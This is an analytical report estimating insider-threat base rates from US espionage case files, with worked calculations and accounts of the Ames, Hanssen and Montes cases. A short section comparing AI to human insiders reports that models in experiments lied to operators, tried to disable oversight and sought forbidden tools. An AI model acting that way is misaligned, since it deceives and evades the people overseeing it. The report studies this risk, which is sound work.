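# Insider Threat Base Rates from Espionage, Sabotage and Data Theft Cases, and Whether They Apply to AI Systems

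## What an insider is and what a base rate requires

An insider threat is the danger an organization faces from people who have access to its buildings, systems or secrets, such as employees and contractors. Governments worry most about officials who spy for other countries. Companies more often deal with departing salespeople who copy customer lists or dismissed technicians who delete databases.

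Researchers know a good deal about how insider betrayals happen and much less about how often. A base rate is the frequency of an event in a defined population over a defined period, before considering anything specific to an individual. Estimating one for insider betrayal requires information about people who had the same access and did not abuse it, and about those who abused it without being caught. A case file describes one offender and usually contains nothing about either group.

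### Who counts as an insider

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contain the October 2011 executive order that set up the Task Force, a US interagency body, and the national policy of November 2012. The policy defines an insider as any person with authorized access to any US government resource, including staff, buildings, information and networks. The insider threat is the danger that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The policy therefore covers an analyst who opens an infected attachment as well as a spy. The *insider threat* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives one definition based on harm to the country and another based on harm to an organization's own operations and assets.

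In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security authority, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute instead reserve "insider" for a person who "betrays trust" through conduct that could do harm. The organization extends trust by granting access, and the insider exploits that access or intends to.

The Task Force's insiders are everyone with access, the denominator of a base rate, while Martin and Mercer's are only the few who betray, the numerator. Britain's National Protective Security Authority has used the word both ways. NPSA (2023) explained that it had previously defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access, and that its Insider Data Collection Study of 2009 and 2013 used that definition. From May 2023 it defined an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to the organization's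 resources or knowledge of them.

The Task Force's definition is closer to Martin and Mercer's than the wording suggests, because Martin and Mercer also treat intent as a matter of degree and allow for insiders who do harm unwittingly. That is hard to reconcile with the word "betrays", since it is hard to betray someone's trust without knowing it.

Other bodies have moved toward the broad definition. Carnegie Mellon University (2006), in a study with the US Secret Service, counted only people who intentionally exceeded or misused their access. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) also included unintentional harm and workplace violence in the university's guide for employers.

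When counting cases, it helps to separate access from wrongdoing. An insider is a person or system with authorized access to an organization's information, equipment or people. A malicious insider knowingly misuses that access, and careless mistakes go into a separate count. *Defining Insider Threats*, a web page from CISA, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure, makes much the same distinctions but adds that the malicious insider seeks personal gain or acts on a grievance. That test is too narrow, because an official who hands over documents out of conviction alone has still knowingly misused their access.

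### Espionage, leaking, sabotage and data theft

Four kinds of malicious insider activity recur in the case collections. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI safety group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, cites a known case of each.

- Espionage is covert spying to obtain confidential information for someone else's advantage, usually a foreign government's. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to Moscow.
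- Leaking is the deliberate disclosure of classified information to the media. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent intelligence reports and diplomatic cables to online outlets.
- Sabotage is deliberate harm to an organization's physical or virtual infrastructure. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer of San Francisco's telecommunications department, denied the city administrative control over parts of its own fiber-optic network.
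- Data theft is the taking of information without permission, whether or not anyone else ever receives it. Harold Martin, an IT specialist at a defense contractor, kept classified papers and digital files at his home and in his car.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Childs fits CISA's description of sabotage, which includes deliberate refusal to follow IT procedures. He fits less well in *Categories of Insider Threats*, from INSA, an association of US intelligence contractors and agencies, because it treats sabotage as the destruction of property. INSA also groups theft of company secrets with theft of national defense information, so an engineer who takes a blueprint to a rival firm can be put in the same category as someone who takes war plans. *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* (2013), from the Federation of American Scientists, criticizes the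 2012 policy for treating those three groups alike. The one clear exclusion is legally protected whistleblowing. The 2011 executive order bars agencies from using insider threat programs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, so a lawful complaint to an inspector general is not an insider case.

### Why the comparison with AI arose

People who estimate the danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developer or deployer did not intend, have looked to human insiders because these systems also have legitimate access and may hide what they do with it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI models now run on classified US military networks, and that in experiments models have lied to their operators, tried to disable oversight and covertly sought tools they were not supposed to use. They call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from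 the human one, but grant that behavior in adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Martin and Mercer think their definition of an insider works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". In an earlier commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, they predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones. These comparisons concern position and opportunity and do not include a frequency, and whether frequencies observed in people apply to AI is a separate dispute. Most official US definitions also refer to "a person", as Pistillo and colleagues note, so an AI agent with a clerk's login is counted neither among the wrongdoers nor in the headcount.

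### What a base rate needs

A usable base rate requires four things: an event to count, a population, a period, and the chance that someone detects the event when it happens. Suppose an agency has employed 10,000 people at any one time for the past twenty years and has caught four employees spying in that period.

The natural unit is the person-year, one person holding access for one year. The agency's 10,000 people over 20 years make up 200,000 person-years, so its known rate of espionage is 4 / 200,000, or 2 per 100,000 person-years. This unit can be used to compare a small office watched for decades with a large ministry watched for a few months.

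The rate depends on which events are counted, even when the staff stays the same. If the security office also counts sixteen employees whom it caught leaking or stealing files, the total rises to twenty and the rate to 10 per 100,000. If it adds 600 careless mishandlings of documents, the rate passes 300. Including negligence raises real counts too, because carelessness is far more common than malice. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, following a 2017 list from the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, ranks negligent insiders as the most frequent, then malicious ones, then people coerced by blackmail or intimidation. Its negligent group includes employees who knowingly skip a security step because it is inconvenient or a supervisor is in a hurry, so counting only deliberate acts would not fully separate malice from negligence.

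The choice of population matters as much. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 10,000 could ever open the most sensitive files, and that all four spies came from that group. The rate for that group is 4 / 40,000, or 10 per 100,000, five times the rate for the whole agency. The denominator can also be too small. The 2012 policy counts contractors, subcontractors, consultants and members of the armed forces as "employees", and the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) does the same. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin were both contractors, so an analyst who counts them but divides by the number of civil servants will get a rate that is too high. Definitions that cover anyone who ever had access put every former employee in the denominator, and few organizations know how many of those there are.

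Choosing a population means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability for a new case. A newly hired network administrator at the invented agency belongs to several classes, such as all staff, staff with access to the most sensitive files, and staff who can alter the logs. Each class has its own rate, and there is no formula for choosing the right one. The usual compromise is to use the narrowest class that still contains enough cases to estimate a rate, but four cases in twenty years do not allow much narrowing.

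An average can hide changes over time. If all four spies began within the same five years, the agency's annual rate was 8 per 100,000 in those years and zero in the other fifteen, although the twenty-year average is 2. People also confuse annual and lifetime figures. At 2 per 100,000 a year, an employee who stays for twenty-five years has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a known spy at some point in that career, which sounds far more alarming than the annual rate, though the underlying risk is the same.

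The known rate also depends on the chance of detection. If the agency doubles its monitoring and catches twice as many spies, its known rate doubles although no more of its staff have turned. With no monitoring, its known rate would be zero. Martin and Mercer point out that capable insiders hide, so organizations that find no insiders tend to conclude that they had none.

### From known cases to true ones

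The undetected share is the fraction of cases that never come to light. What remains is the share detected, and it turns a known rate into a true one:

true rate = known rate / share detected

If the hypothetical agency catches half of its spies, the four it knows about are half of a total of eight, and the true rate is 2 / 0.5 = 4 per 100,000 person-years. If it catches one in ten, the total is forty and the true rate is 2 / 0.1 = 20 per 100,000.

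Correcting a count for missing cases means dividing it by the share of all cases that the count includes. The Carnegie Mellon collection, for example, holds more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. A case gets in only if someone noticed the act, someone brought charges or sued, the case succeeded and the facts became public. If an employer quietly dismisses a thief, the theft has been detected but the collection misses it. The divisor should therefore be the chance that a case meets all four conditions, which must be lower than the chance of discovery alone. Even the corrected count would not give a rate, because the collection has no figure for the population the cases came from.

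A rate describes how many people turn each year. A security officer may care more about how many are at work in the building today. That is prevalence, the share of a population that is betraying its employer at one moment:

prevalence = new cases per year × average duration / population

Similarly, a hotel where two guests arrive each day and each stays five nights has about ten guests on any given night. If the invented agency detects half its spies, the four it caught imply eight cases in twenty years, or 0.4 new cases a year. If a spy works for five years on average before being caught, leaving or dying, the agency has 0.4 × 5 = 2 spies at any moment, a prevalence of 2 / 10,000, or 1 in 5,000. The table shows the prevalence under other assumptions about the same four caught spies.

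| Share detected | Actual cases in 20 years | True rate per 100,000 person-years | Prevalence if cases last 5 years | Prevalence if cases last 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Half | 8 | 4 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| A quarter | 16 | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,250 |
| A tenth | 40 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |

The extremes differ by a factor of twenty, and the agency's own files are equally compatible with every cell.

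Both formulas rest on conditions that real data often violate. The prevalence formula assumes a steady state, with new cases starting at a roughly constant rate in a population of roughly constant size. An agency that doubled its staff last year, or whose main adversary has just collapsed, does not meet that condition.

The average duration must also include the cases nobody caught, which is easy to get wrong because only the caught ones have a known length. A caught spy's duration is the detection lag, the time between the first harmful act and its discovery, while an uncaught spy's lasts until the person leaves or loses access. Suppose half the spies are caught, after four years on average, and the other half work for an average of sixteen years until they retire. The true average is then ten years, and the agency has four spies at any moment. Using only the four years from the case files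 would give an estimate of 1.6 spies.

Counts of known cases also understate recent insider activity. If discovery usually takes several years, most of the people who turned last year are still working undetected, so a count that runs up to the present will show a decline that may only reflect the delay in discovery.

Small numbers of cases also make the rate uncertain, even before correcting for undetected cases. Four known cases in 200,000 person-years are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a long-run rate of known cases anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per 100,000 person-years. If the agency had caught nobody, that rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000, using the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of person-years. A clean record over a short period or among a small staff is therefore weak evidence of safety.

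More years of records would narrow that range but would not help estimate the share of spies detected. Estimating that share requires evidence beyond the list of caught spies, such as the adversary's own records of whom it had recruited, or a test in which the security office plants known violations and counts how many its staff find.

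## Spy case files and the rate they imply

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Department of Defense, keeps the main public record of Americans who spied against their own country. The department founded it in 1986, a year after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for about twenty years. Its researchers code each case from newspapers, court papers, biographies and other public sources. Herbig (2017) counts 209 people in the center's fourth public report, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*.

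That list gives only the numerator of the rate. The denominator has to come from another source because it includes Americans who held clearances and did not spy, and nobody counted them for most of the period.

### How a case gets into the database

The total depends heavily on who qualifies as a spy. In the late 1980s a Defense Intelligence Agency study listed 54 cases among people connected with the Defense Department, and Sandia, a government laboratory, listed 92 Americans prosecuted for espionage. PERSEREC's own first count, by Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, reached 117 after the researchers had reviewed more than 150 candidates. The database now admits a person on any one of five grounds:

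- A court convicted them of espionage, or of conspiring or attempting to commit it, or they admitted that they intended to.
- Prosecutors charged them with espionage, and they killed themselves before the trial or sentencing ended.
- There was clear evidence of actual or attempted espionage but no prosecution, because they defected or died, or because the government let them retire, gave them immunity, exchanged them or discharged them from the military.
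- There was clear evidence of espionage, but a plea bargain reduced the case to another offense, such as mishandling classified documents.
- Prosecutors charged them with acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign power, and evidence exists that they collected information and passed it on, or meant to.

Wood and Wiskoff used the first three. Later editions added the plea bargains and the foreign agents, and the total rose to 150 people in Herbig and Wiskoff's *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002), to 173 in Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), and then to 209. For the 2002 edition, the researchers also moved cases from the Second World War and its aftermath into a separate database and started the main one in 1947, so that edition's net gain of 33 understates the number of new names.

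Many of the additions are old cases that surfaced late. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer who worked for several government agencies, began spying for Cuba in 1983. Prosecutors indicted her in 2004 but did not unseal the indictment until 2013. Using data up to June 1991, Wood and Wiskoff found 48 people who had begun spying in the 1980s. By 2017 Herbig had found 74, an increase of more than half. Almost all of the 74 were conventional spies who passed defense secrets to a foreign government, so broader criteria for inclusion account for little of the increase.

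Open sources also miss cases that the government knows about. Herbig and Wiskoff write that official records include more espionage cases than their database does, some still classified and some never prosecuted because a trial would have revealed secrets in open court. The database therefore undercounts detected spies, and it also omits those who were never caught.

### Three groups of spies

Herbig sorts the 209 people by when they began spying, because she reasons that the pressures of the time shape the decision. This suits a base rate, which counts new cases per year. If she had sorted them by arrest date, each year's figure would mix people who had started a month earlier with people who had started decades earlier. The table gives her counts.

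| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Held no clearance when they began | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Clearance status unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Volunteers, where known | 34 of 67 | 47 of 74 | 39 of 66 |
| Money was the only or main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 15 | 13 | 24 |
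| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |

The 1980s produced more spies than the previous 33 years, and nearly two in five failed before handing anything over. Herbig attributes this to an influx of young, low-ranking servicemen who offered secrets for cash. Twenty-eight of the 74 began by contacting a foreign embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watched the embassies spies were likely to contact.

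Spies who volunteered outnumbered those who were recruited in every group, narrowly before 1980 and by a wider margin afterward. Foreign intelligence services did most of the recruiting, though friends and relatives recruited about two in five of the recruited spies from 1980 on. Walker recruited members of his family. Because volunteers need no approach from outside, an estimate of how often insiders turn cannot be based on how hard foreign services try to recruit them.

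The data on motives are less reliable. Coders inferred motives from published accounts, and Herbig calls ranking one above another subjective, partly because spies tend to describe their own motives favorably once caught. Even so, the shift after 1990 is large. Divided loyalty, meaning a commitment to another country or cause ahead of the United States, was the leading motive almost as often as money. Herbig's summary puts money at 28 percent for these years, but that is its share of all 134 motives recorded for the group, including minor ones. Money played some part for 37 of the 67 people, or 55 percent.

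Spies who began after 1990 were also older, and three-quarters were civilians, compared with about half before. Half were at least 40 when they began. The Soviet Union and its allies were the intended recipients in about two-thirds of the attempts and deliveries by people who began in the 1980s. Among those who began after 1990, Russia and the former Eastern Bloc were the intended recipients in 13 percent, and Asian countries, chiefly China, in 29 percent.

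### Counting the people who did not spy

Congress ordered the first official count of security clearances in 2010. Earlier figures were rough estimates that proved unreliable, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012). The government first reported 4.2 million people with clearances for 2010, then revised the figure to 4.7 million because the original count had left out people who were eligible for access to classified information but were not using it (Security Magazine, 2012).

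Every rate below is affected by whether it counts everyone eligible for access to classified material or only those "in access." A person is eligible once investigators have checked their background and an official has approved them. They are in access only after a briefing that admits them to classified material. Many soldiers are eligible in case a posting suddenly requires it and never see a classified document. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives both figures for 1 October 2019: 4,243,937 people were eligible, and 2,949,756 of them were in access.

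The security-cleared population was 4,917,751 in October 2012, according to FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. It peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4,249,053 in 2015, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. The steepest fall, 12.3 percent, came in fiscal 2014. Aftergood (2015), in *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year*, notes that most of the people removed had no access to secrets to begin with. Removing them would raise the rate per eligible person by about 14 percent even if the number of spies stayed the same.

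The newest figure is less certain. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports roughly 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026, up from about 4.6 million in fiscal 2021. It cites a government progress report but attributes the data to the Department of War, so it is unclear how fully the figure covers civilian agencies.

### The rate, step by step

The calculation for 1990–2015 has three steps.

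1. Of the 67 people who began spying in those years, 37 held a clearance at the time. The period covers 26 years, so the average is 37 / 26, or about 1.4 new cases a year.
2. The official counts made since 2010 run from about 4.1 to 5.1 million eligible people. Earlier years have no official count, and 4 million is a reasonable round figure for the whole period. Over 26 years that makes 104 million person-years.
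3. The known rate is 37 / 104 million, or about 0.36 per million person-years.

Each year, about one in every three million Americans with clearances began spying and was later publicly identified. The invented agency in the previous section had four known spies in 200,000 person-years, or 20 per million person-years, more than fifty times the American rate. Over a 25-year career, the American rate comes to about 1 person in 110,000.

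The rate for the 1980s is calculated the same way, but the denominator is less reliable. Fifty people who held clearances began to spy during the decade, or five a year. Without an official count of the cleared population for those years, the rate should be calculated for several possible population sizes.

| Period in which spying began | Cleared people who began | New cases per year | Rate per million person-years if 3 million were cleared | If 4 million | If 5 million |
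|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 5.0 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 1.4 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Under any of these assumptions, the known rate was about one per million or more in the 1980s and well under that before and after. The cleared population was surely smaller in some years and larger in others, so the columns give only a range for the rate. FAS thinks the Cold War total may at times have exceeded the 2012 total of 4.9 million.

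The rate also differs by clearance level. Of the 37 cleared people who began after 1990, 26 held Top Secret clearances, many with access to specially restricted intelligence, and 11 held Secret clearances. The number of people eligible for Top Secret material stayed close to 1.4 million in official counts from 2011 to 2019. One new case a year in that group is a rate of about 0.7 per million. The rate for the 2.9 million people at lower levels is about 0.15 per million, roughly a fifth as high. Top Secret holders may be more tempted or more useful to a foreign buyer, but investigators probably also watch them more closely, and prosecutors may take their cases more seriously. The counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

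### How well the figure holds up

The count of cleared people for the 1980s is missing, but a larger cleared population could explain the whole drop in the rate after 1989 only if it had been about 14 million, three and a half times its later size. Even with 6 million cleared people, more than any official count has ever shown, the 1980s rate would be 0.83 per million, over twice the later rate.

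A more serious worry is that the meaning of "espionage" widened. Herbig distinguishes classic espionage, in which someone passes protected defense information to a foreign government, from leaks, work as an unregistered foreign agent, breaches of export controls and economic espionage. Classic cases, including those that also fit another type, made up 94 and 95 percent of the two Cold War groups but only 78 percent of the post-1990 group. If the later rate included offenses that nobody would have counted in 1965, the real fall since the 1980s would be steeper than it looks.

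Herbig's tables list 138 people across all three periods who held a clearance when they began, and 134 of them committed classic espionage. At most four cleared people are therefore in the numerator only because of the newer categories. Leaks need separate handling because Herbig also codes them as classic espionage. The post-1990 group includes seven leakers, at least one of whom, the former CIA officer John Kiriakou, no longer had a clearance when he began. Excluding as many as six leakers and four others leaves 27 people, about one a year, and a rate of 0.26 per million. These exclusions lower the rate but do not change its order of magnitude. Herbig's table also lists Edward Snowden separately from the seven leakers, but the group's total of 67 excludes him. Including him would raise the rate before exclusions by less than 3 percent.

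Of the 67 people in the database's post-1990 group, 29 (43 percent) had no clearance, including a pizza parlor clerk, a truck driver and a taekwondo instructor. Dividing all 67 by the cleared population would give 0.64 per million, which overstates the rate among cleared people because those 29 were not part of that population.

Some of the 62 uncleared offenders from all three periods were nevertheless insiders of a kind. Herbig sorts them by how they got their information:

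- Twenty-one had an accomplice with a current clearance, like Gwendolyn Myers, whose husband brought secrets home from the State Department. One more relied on an accomplice's memory.
- Sixteen passed unclassified information, which American law can still punish.
- Ten drew on what they remembered from an earlier job, and two had kept documents after losing access.
- Five stole classified material, five passed information that was restricted but not classified, and two merely claimed to have access.

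Accomplices add people without adding betrayals, because the husband or partner with the clearance is normally in the database already. Former clearance holders do add betrayals. Robert Hoffman, a Navy submarine specialist, retired in 2011 and within about a year was writing out secrets from memory for men he thought were Russian agents but who worked for the FBI. Six of the post-1990 group were former holders, and adding them would raise the total from 37 to 43 and the rate to 0.41 per million. Former holders would then belong in the denominator too, which would lower that rate by an unknown amount.

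A rate for cleared people also leaves out insiders whom the government never vetted. Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a Washington company that transcribed secret testimony for Congress. He had no clearance, but he took home a pile of secret papers and offered it to the Soviets. He was an insider by the definition in the previous section because his employer let him handle the documents, but he is not included in either the number of spies or the number of cleared people used to calculate the rate.

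Changes in prosecution policy are harder to correct for, because they affect whether a case becomes public. Wood and Wiskoff point to the Carter administration's decision in 1977 to prosecute espionage aggressively. Before that, a serviceman who telephoned an embassy might have been quietly discharged. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute a threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s partly to the new policy, along with a law that set rules for secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents and another that let prosecutors handle classified evidence in court without disclosing it. The 2008 edition charted the number of known spies active each year, which peaked in 1985, but Herbig warned that the chart might reflect prosecutions more than spying.

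Policy can explain part of the rise into the 1980s, but it explains the fall afterward poorly, because prosecutors did not become more lenient. Since 2001 they have charged twice as many people with acting as foreign agents as in any earlier decade, and since 2009 they have pursued leakers with an aggressiveness that had few precedents. If policy alone determined the count, it should have kept rising. A likelier cause is the collapse of the Soviet Union, the main customer, along with the disappearance of the young servicemen who had been trying to sell to it. The number of people who succeeded in passing something supports this explanation. There were 45 in the 1980s group, or 4.5 a year, and 48 after 1990, or fewer than two a year, which is about the same rate as before 1980.

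The definition of an attempt has the opposite effect on the rate. Of the 67 people in the post-1990 group, 19 were caught before they had given anything to a foreign recipient, some of them in FBI stings like the one that caught Hoffman. They had shown they were willing to betray, which is what a base rate of betrayal should measure. But stings also catch people who might never have met a real buyer, so the known rate rises as the FBI runs more of them.

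The post-1990 rate is too low because people who began spying in 2012 or 2014 had hardly had time to be caught when the database closed in 2015. With only 37 cases, chance alone means the long-run known rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.49 per million, even if the 4 million were exact.

The known rate for 1990–2015 is between about 0.2 and 0.6 per million person-years, depending on which offenses are included, how former clearance holders are treated, and which of the two counts of the cleared population is used. This rate covers only publicly identified spies, and the case files cannot show what share of all spies they are.

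### After 2015

Herbig's data end in 2015, and her method makes them hard to extend from news reports. If the rate had stayed at 0.36 per million, a cleared population of 4.2 to 5.5 million would produce 1.5 to 2 new publicly known cases a year, or six to eight in the four years from 2023 to 2026. A four-year count of about two to thirteen would be compatible with an unchanged rate.

A count of recent Justice Department prosecutions would also measure how many spies were caught rather than how many people began spying. Someone arrested in 2024 may have begun in 1995 and so belong to the post-1990 group. Herbig and Wiskoff report that in the 1990s about two Americans a year began to spy while about three a year were caught, so a tally of arrests would have overstated the rate of new cases by half. A run of arrests in the mid-2020s could reflect more spying, better detection or the clearing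 of old cases. Distinguishing among these requires the start dates, which often come out at sentencing or later.

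## How long caught spies went undetected

The longer spies go undetected after their first act, the more of them are at work at any one time and the more cases a recent count misses. Herbig sorted the 209 people in the PERSEREC database by how long they spied. The table gives the number in each category, with her percentages for each group.

| Began spying | People | Caught before passing anything | Spied for less than 1 year | Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | Spied for 5 years or more |
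|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 (9%) | 14 (20%) | 23 (34%) | 25 (37%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 (39%) | 10 (13%) | 16 (22%) | 19 (26%) |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 (28%) | 14 (21%) | 22 (33%) | 12 (18%) |

The share of caught spies who had spied for five years or more fell steadily, from 37 to 26 to 18 percent, which Herbig calls a heartening finding for counterespionage. Much of that fall comes from how the figures are compiled.

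Her percentages include people who never passed anything and so had no spying careers to measure. The 1980s group had the most of them, which lowers its share of long careers even if successful spies lasted as long as before. The next table excludes them.

| Began spying | People who passed information | Spied for less than 1 year | Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | Spied for 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
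| 1947–1979 | 62 | 23% | 37% | 40% |
| 1980–1989 | 45 | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 1990–2015 | 48 | 29% | 46% | 25% |

Among people who delivered something, long careers were about as common in the 1980s as before. Only the drop after 1990 remains, and it is based on 12 long careers among 48 spies. If long careers were equally common in all three periods, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

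### Why recent careers look short

The database includes only spies who were caught. Because the data end in 2015, a person who began in 2010 is included if investigators caught them within about five years but not if it took ten. Anyone in the database who began after 2010 must have been caught in under five years, and the years after 2010 make up about a fifth of the last period. By contrast, investigators had at least 35 years to catch people who began in the 1970s.

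An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 people begin spying at an even pace between 1990 and 2015. Twenty-five last less than a year before being caught, 35 last one to five years, and 40 last five to 25 years, which is close to the proportions in the two earlier groups. By the end of 2015, investigators would have caught about 72 of them, including nearly all the spies with short careers and 31 of the 35 with medium-length ones, but only 17 of the 40 with long ones. Long careers would make up 23 percent of the known cases but 40 percent of all cases.

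Herbig's figures give 25 percent, so truncation could explain all of the drop. If the long careers in the example ran to 15 years instead of 25, the known share would be 31 percent, and truncation would explain a little more than half of the drop. The data cannot show which length is closer to the truth, because the cases that would settle it are still missing. A fair comparison would follow each group for the same time, by counting the spies caught within ten years of starting and leaving out anyone who began less than ten years before the data end.

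Two prosecutions since 2015 exposed long spying careers that are missing from PERSEREC's data. Manuel Rocha, one of the two defendants, joined the State Department in 1981 and rose to be ambassador to Bolivia. The criminal complaint of December 2023 alleged that he had worked for Cuban intelligence since about the year he joined. An undercover FBI agent posing as a Cuban contact had recorded him describing decades of service to Havana, and he pleaded guilty in 2024. By the complaint's dates, he had worked for Cuba for about 34 years when PERSEREC's data ended, and he was not on its list.

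Alexander Yuk Ching Ma left the CIA in 1989. According to court documents, he met Chinese intelligence officers in Hong Kong in March 2001 and helped pass them a large amount of classified information for $50,000. The FBI arrested him in August 2020, and he too pleaded guilty in 2024.

Adding Ma to the post-1990 group raises its share of long careers, meaning five years or more, from 25 to 27 percent. Adding Rocha to the 1980s group raises its share from 42 to 43 percent, assuming that he passed information, which prosecutors did not describe in detail. Every newly discovered spy with a long career will also raise the share for their group.

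### Time spent spying and time to discovery

Herbig's table measures how long people spied, which can differ from the detection lag by many years.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began spying in November 1979, and the FBI arrested him in February 2001. He was active for about nine of those 21 years, because he paused in 1981 and again in 1991. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on a US Navy destroyer, began writing to a jihadist website in London in 2000. Prosecutors charged that he had sent it the plan for a Navy battle group's voyage to the Persian Gulf in the spring of 2001. He left the Navy in 2002, and the FBI arrested him in March 2007, about six years after the alleged leak.

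Ma's arrest date would greatly overstate how long he went undetected. He was arrested 19 years after the Hong Kong meeting, but the FBI had discovered him within about three and a half. The court documents state that the FBI already knew of his ties to Chinese intelligence when it hired him as a contract linguist in Honolulu in 2004, and that it hired him in order to watch him.

The relevant figure for prevalence is the average time spent spying. Herbig's table gives only ranges, so this estimate counts the failures as zero, the shortest careers as half a year and the middle ones as three years. The mean for all 209 people is then 3.6 years if the 56 longest careers averaged ten years, and 5.0 years if they averaged fifteen.

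About 1.4 Americans with clearances began spying each year after 1990 and were later identified. Multiplying by the average spying career gives five to seven active at any one time, or roughly one in every 600,000 to 800,000 people with clearances. This estimate leaves out spies who are never caught, and it is somewhat low even for the rest because some of them have not been caught yet.

### What colleagues noticed

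Official inquiries into Hanssen and two other long-serving spies, Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes, reconstructed what the people around them saw during those years.

Ames was a CIA officer with access to the agency's operations against Soviet intelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) dates his first approach to 16 April 1985, when he left an envelope at the Soviet Embassy in Washington and asked for $50,000. On 13 June he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the best CIA and FBI sources. He kept spying until the FBI arrested him in February 1994, almost nine years after that first approach. The committee thought he might have received about $2.5 million.

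Ames's colleagues noticed his spending while he was posted to Rome from 1986 to 1989. He and his wife ran up telephone bills of $5,000 a month and traveled around Europe, and one officer later said that everyone talked about it. The security officer in Rome raised the spending and Ames's drinking with the senior CIA officer there. Ames had told people that his wife came from a rich Colombian family. Her friends had told the CIA the same when it investigated her background before the marriage, but the agency had not checked her finances in Colombia. His superiors accepted the story, and nobody recorded the matter in his personnel or security file.

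Others noticed that Ames was not reporting some of his meetings with Soviet officials. He had permission to meet Soviet diplomats, supposedly to judge whether the CIA could recruit them, and he used the meetings to deliver documents and collect cash. He was supposed to report each one, but in 1985 he stopped reporting his lunches in Washington with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat. The FBI asked the CIA for the missing reports two or three times and then stopped asking. In Rome, one of his subordinates suspected that he was hiding meetings with another Soviet official. She searched the office database and concluded that he was, but told no senior manager.

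Hanssen came closer to exposure at home. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) recounts that his wife found him reading a message from Soviet military intelligence in their basement in 1981. He played it down to her, confessed to a priest and broke off contact with the Soviets for four years. In 1990 his brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, heard that she had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer, and reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor in the Chicago office. The two men later remembered the conversation differently, but the inspector general concluded that the supervisor had heard enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the report, partly because no FBI rule required him to pass it on.

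Hanssen mishandled secrets so often that colleagues tried informally to limit what he saw. He disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing. He broke into the computers of colleagues and supervisors, then claimed he was demonstrating weak security. His managers left all of this out of his personnel and security files, so people who dealt with him later started without this information.

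Montes had a cleaner record. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, while she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, according to the Defense Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005). She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency the next year, already working for Cuba, and spent 16 years there as an analyst, winning awards that included a certificate from the deputy director of central intelligence. According to the FBI's published account, a colleague told a security official in 1996, on little more than a gut feeling, that Cuban intelligence might be influencing her. The official interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed the interview away.

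PERSEREC's *Espionage and Other Compromises of National Security* (2009), a collection of 139 case summaries for security training, concludes that many disasters might have been avoided if worried coworkers had been willing to step in. That fits the subordinate in Rome but fits the others less well. Hanssen's brother-in-law, Montes's colleague and the security officer in Rome all spoke up, and the people they told did little or nothing.

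The signs also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. When a CIA investigator reviewed 90 employees in one office in 1988, looking for a different suspected spy, he came up with ten suspects and complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that none stood out. That year, a tip about another employee's heavy spending led to a year-long inquiry that ended when the employee showed that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. Ames's claim that his money came from his wife's family was false, but similar explanations were sometimes true.

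### Known losses and unknown culprits

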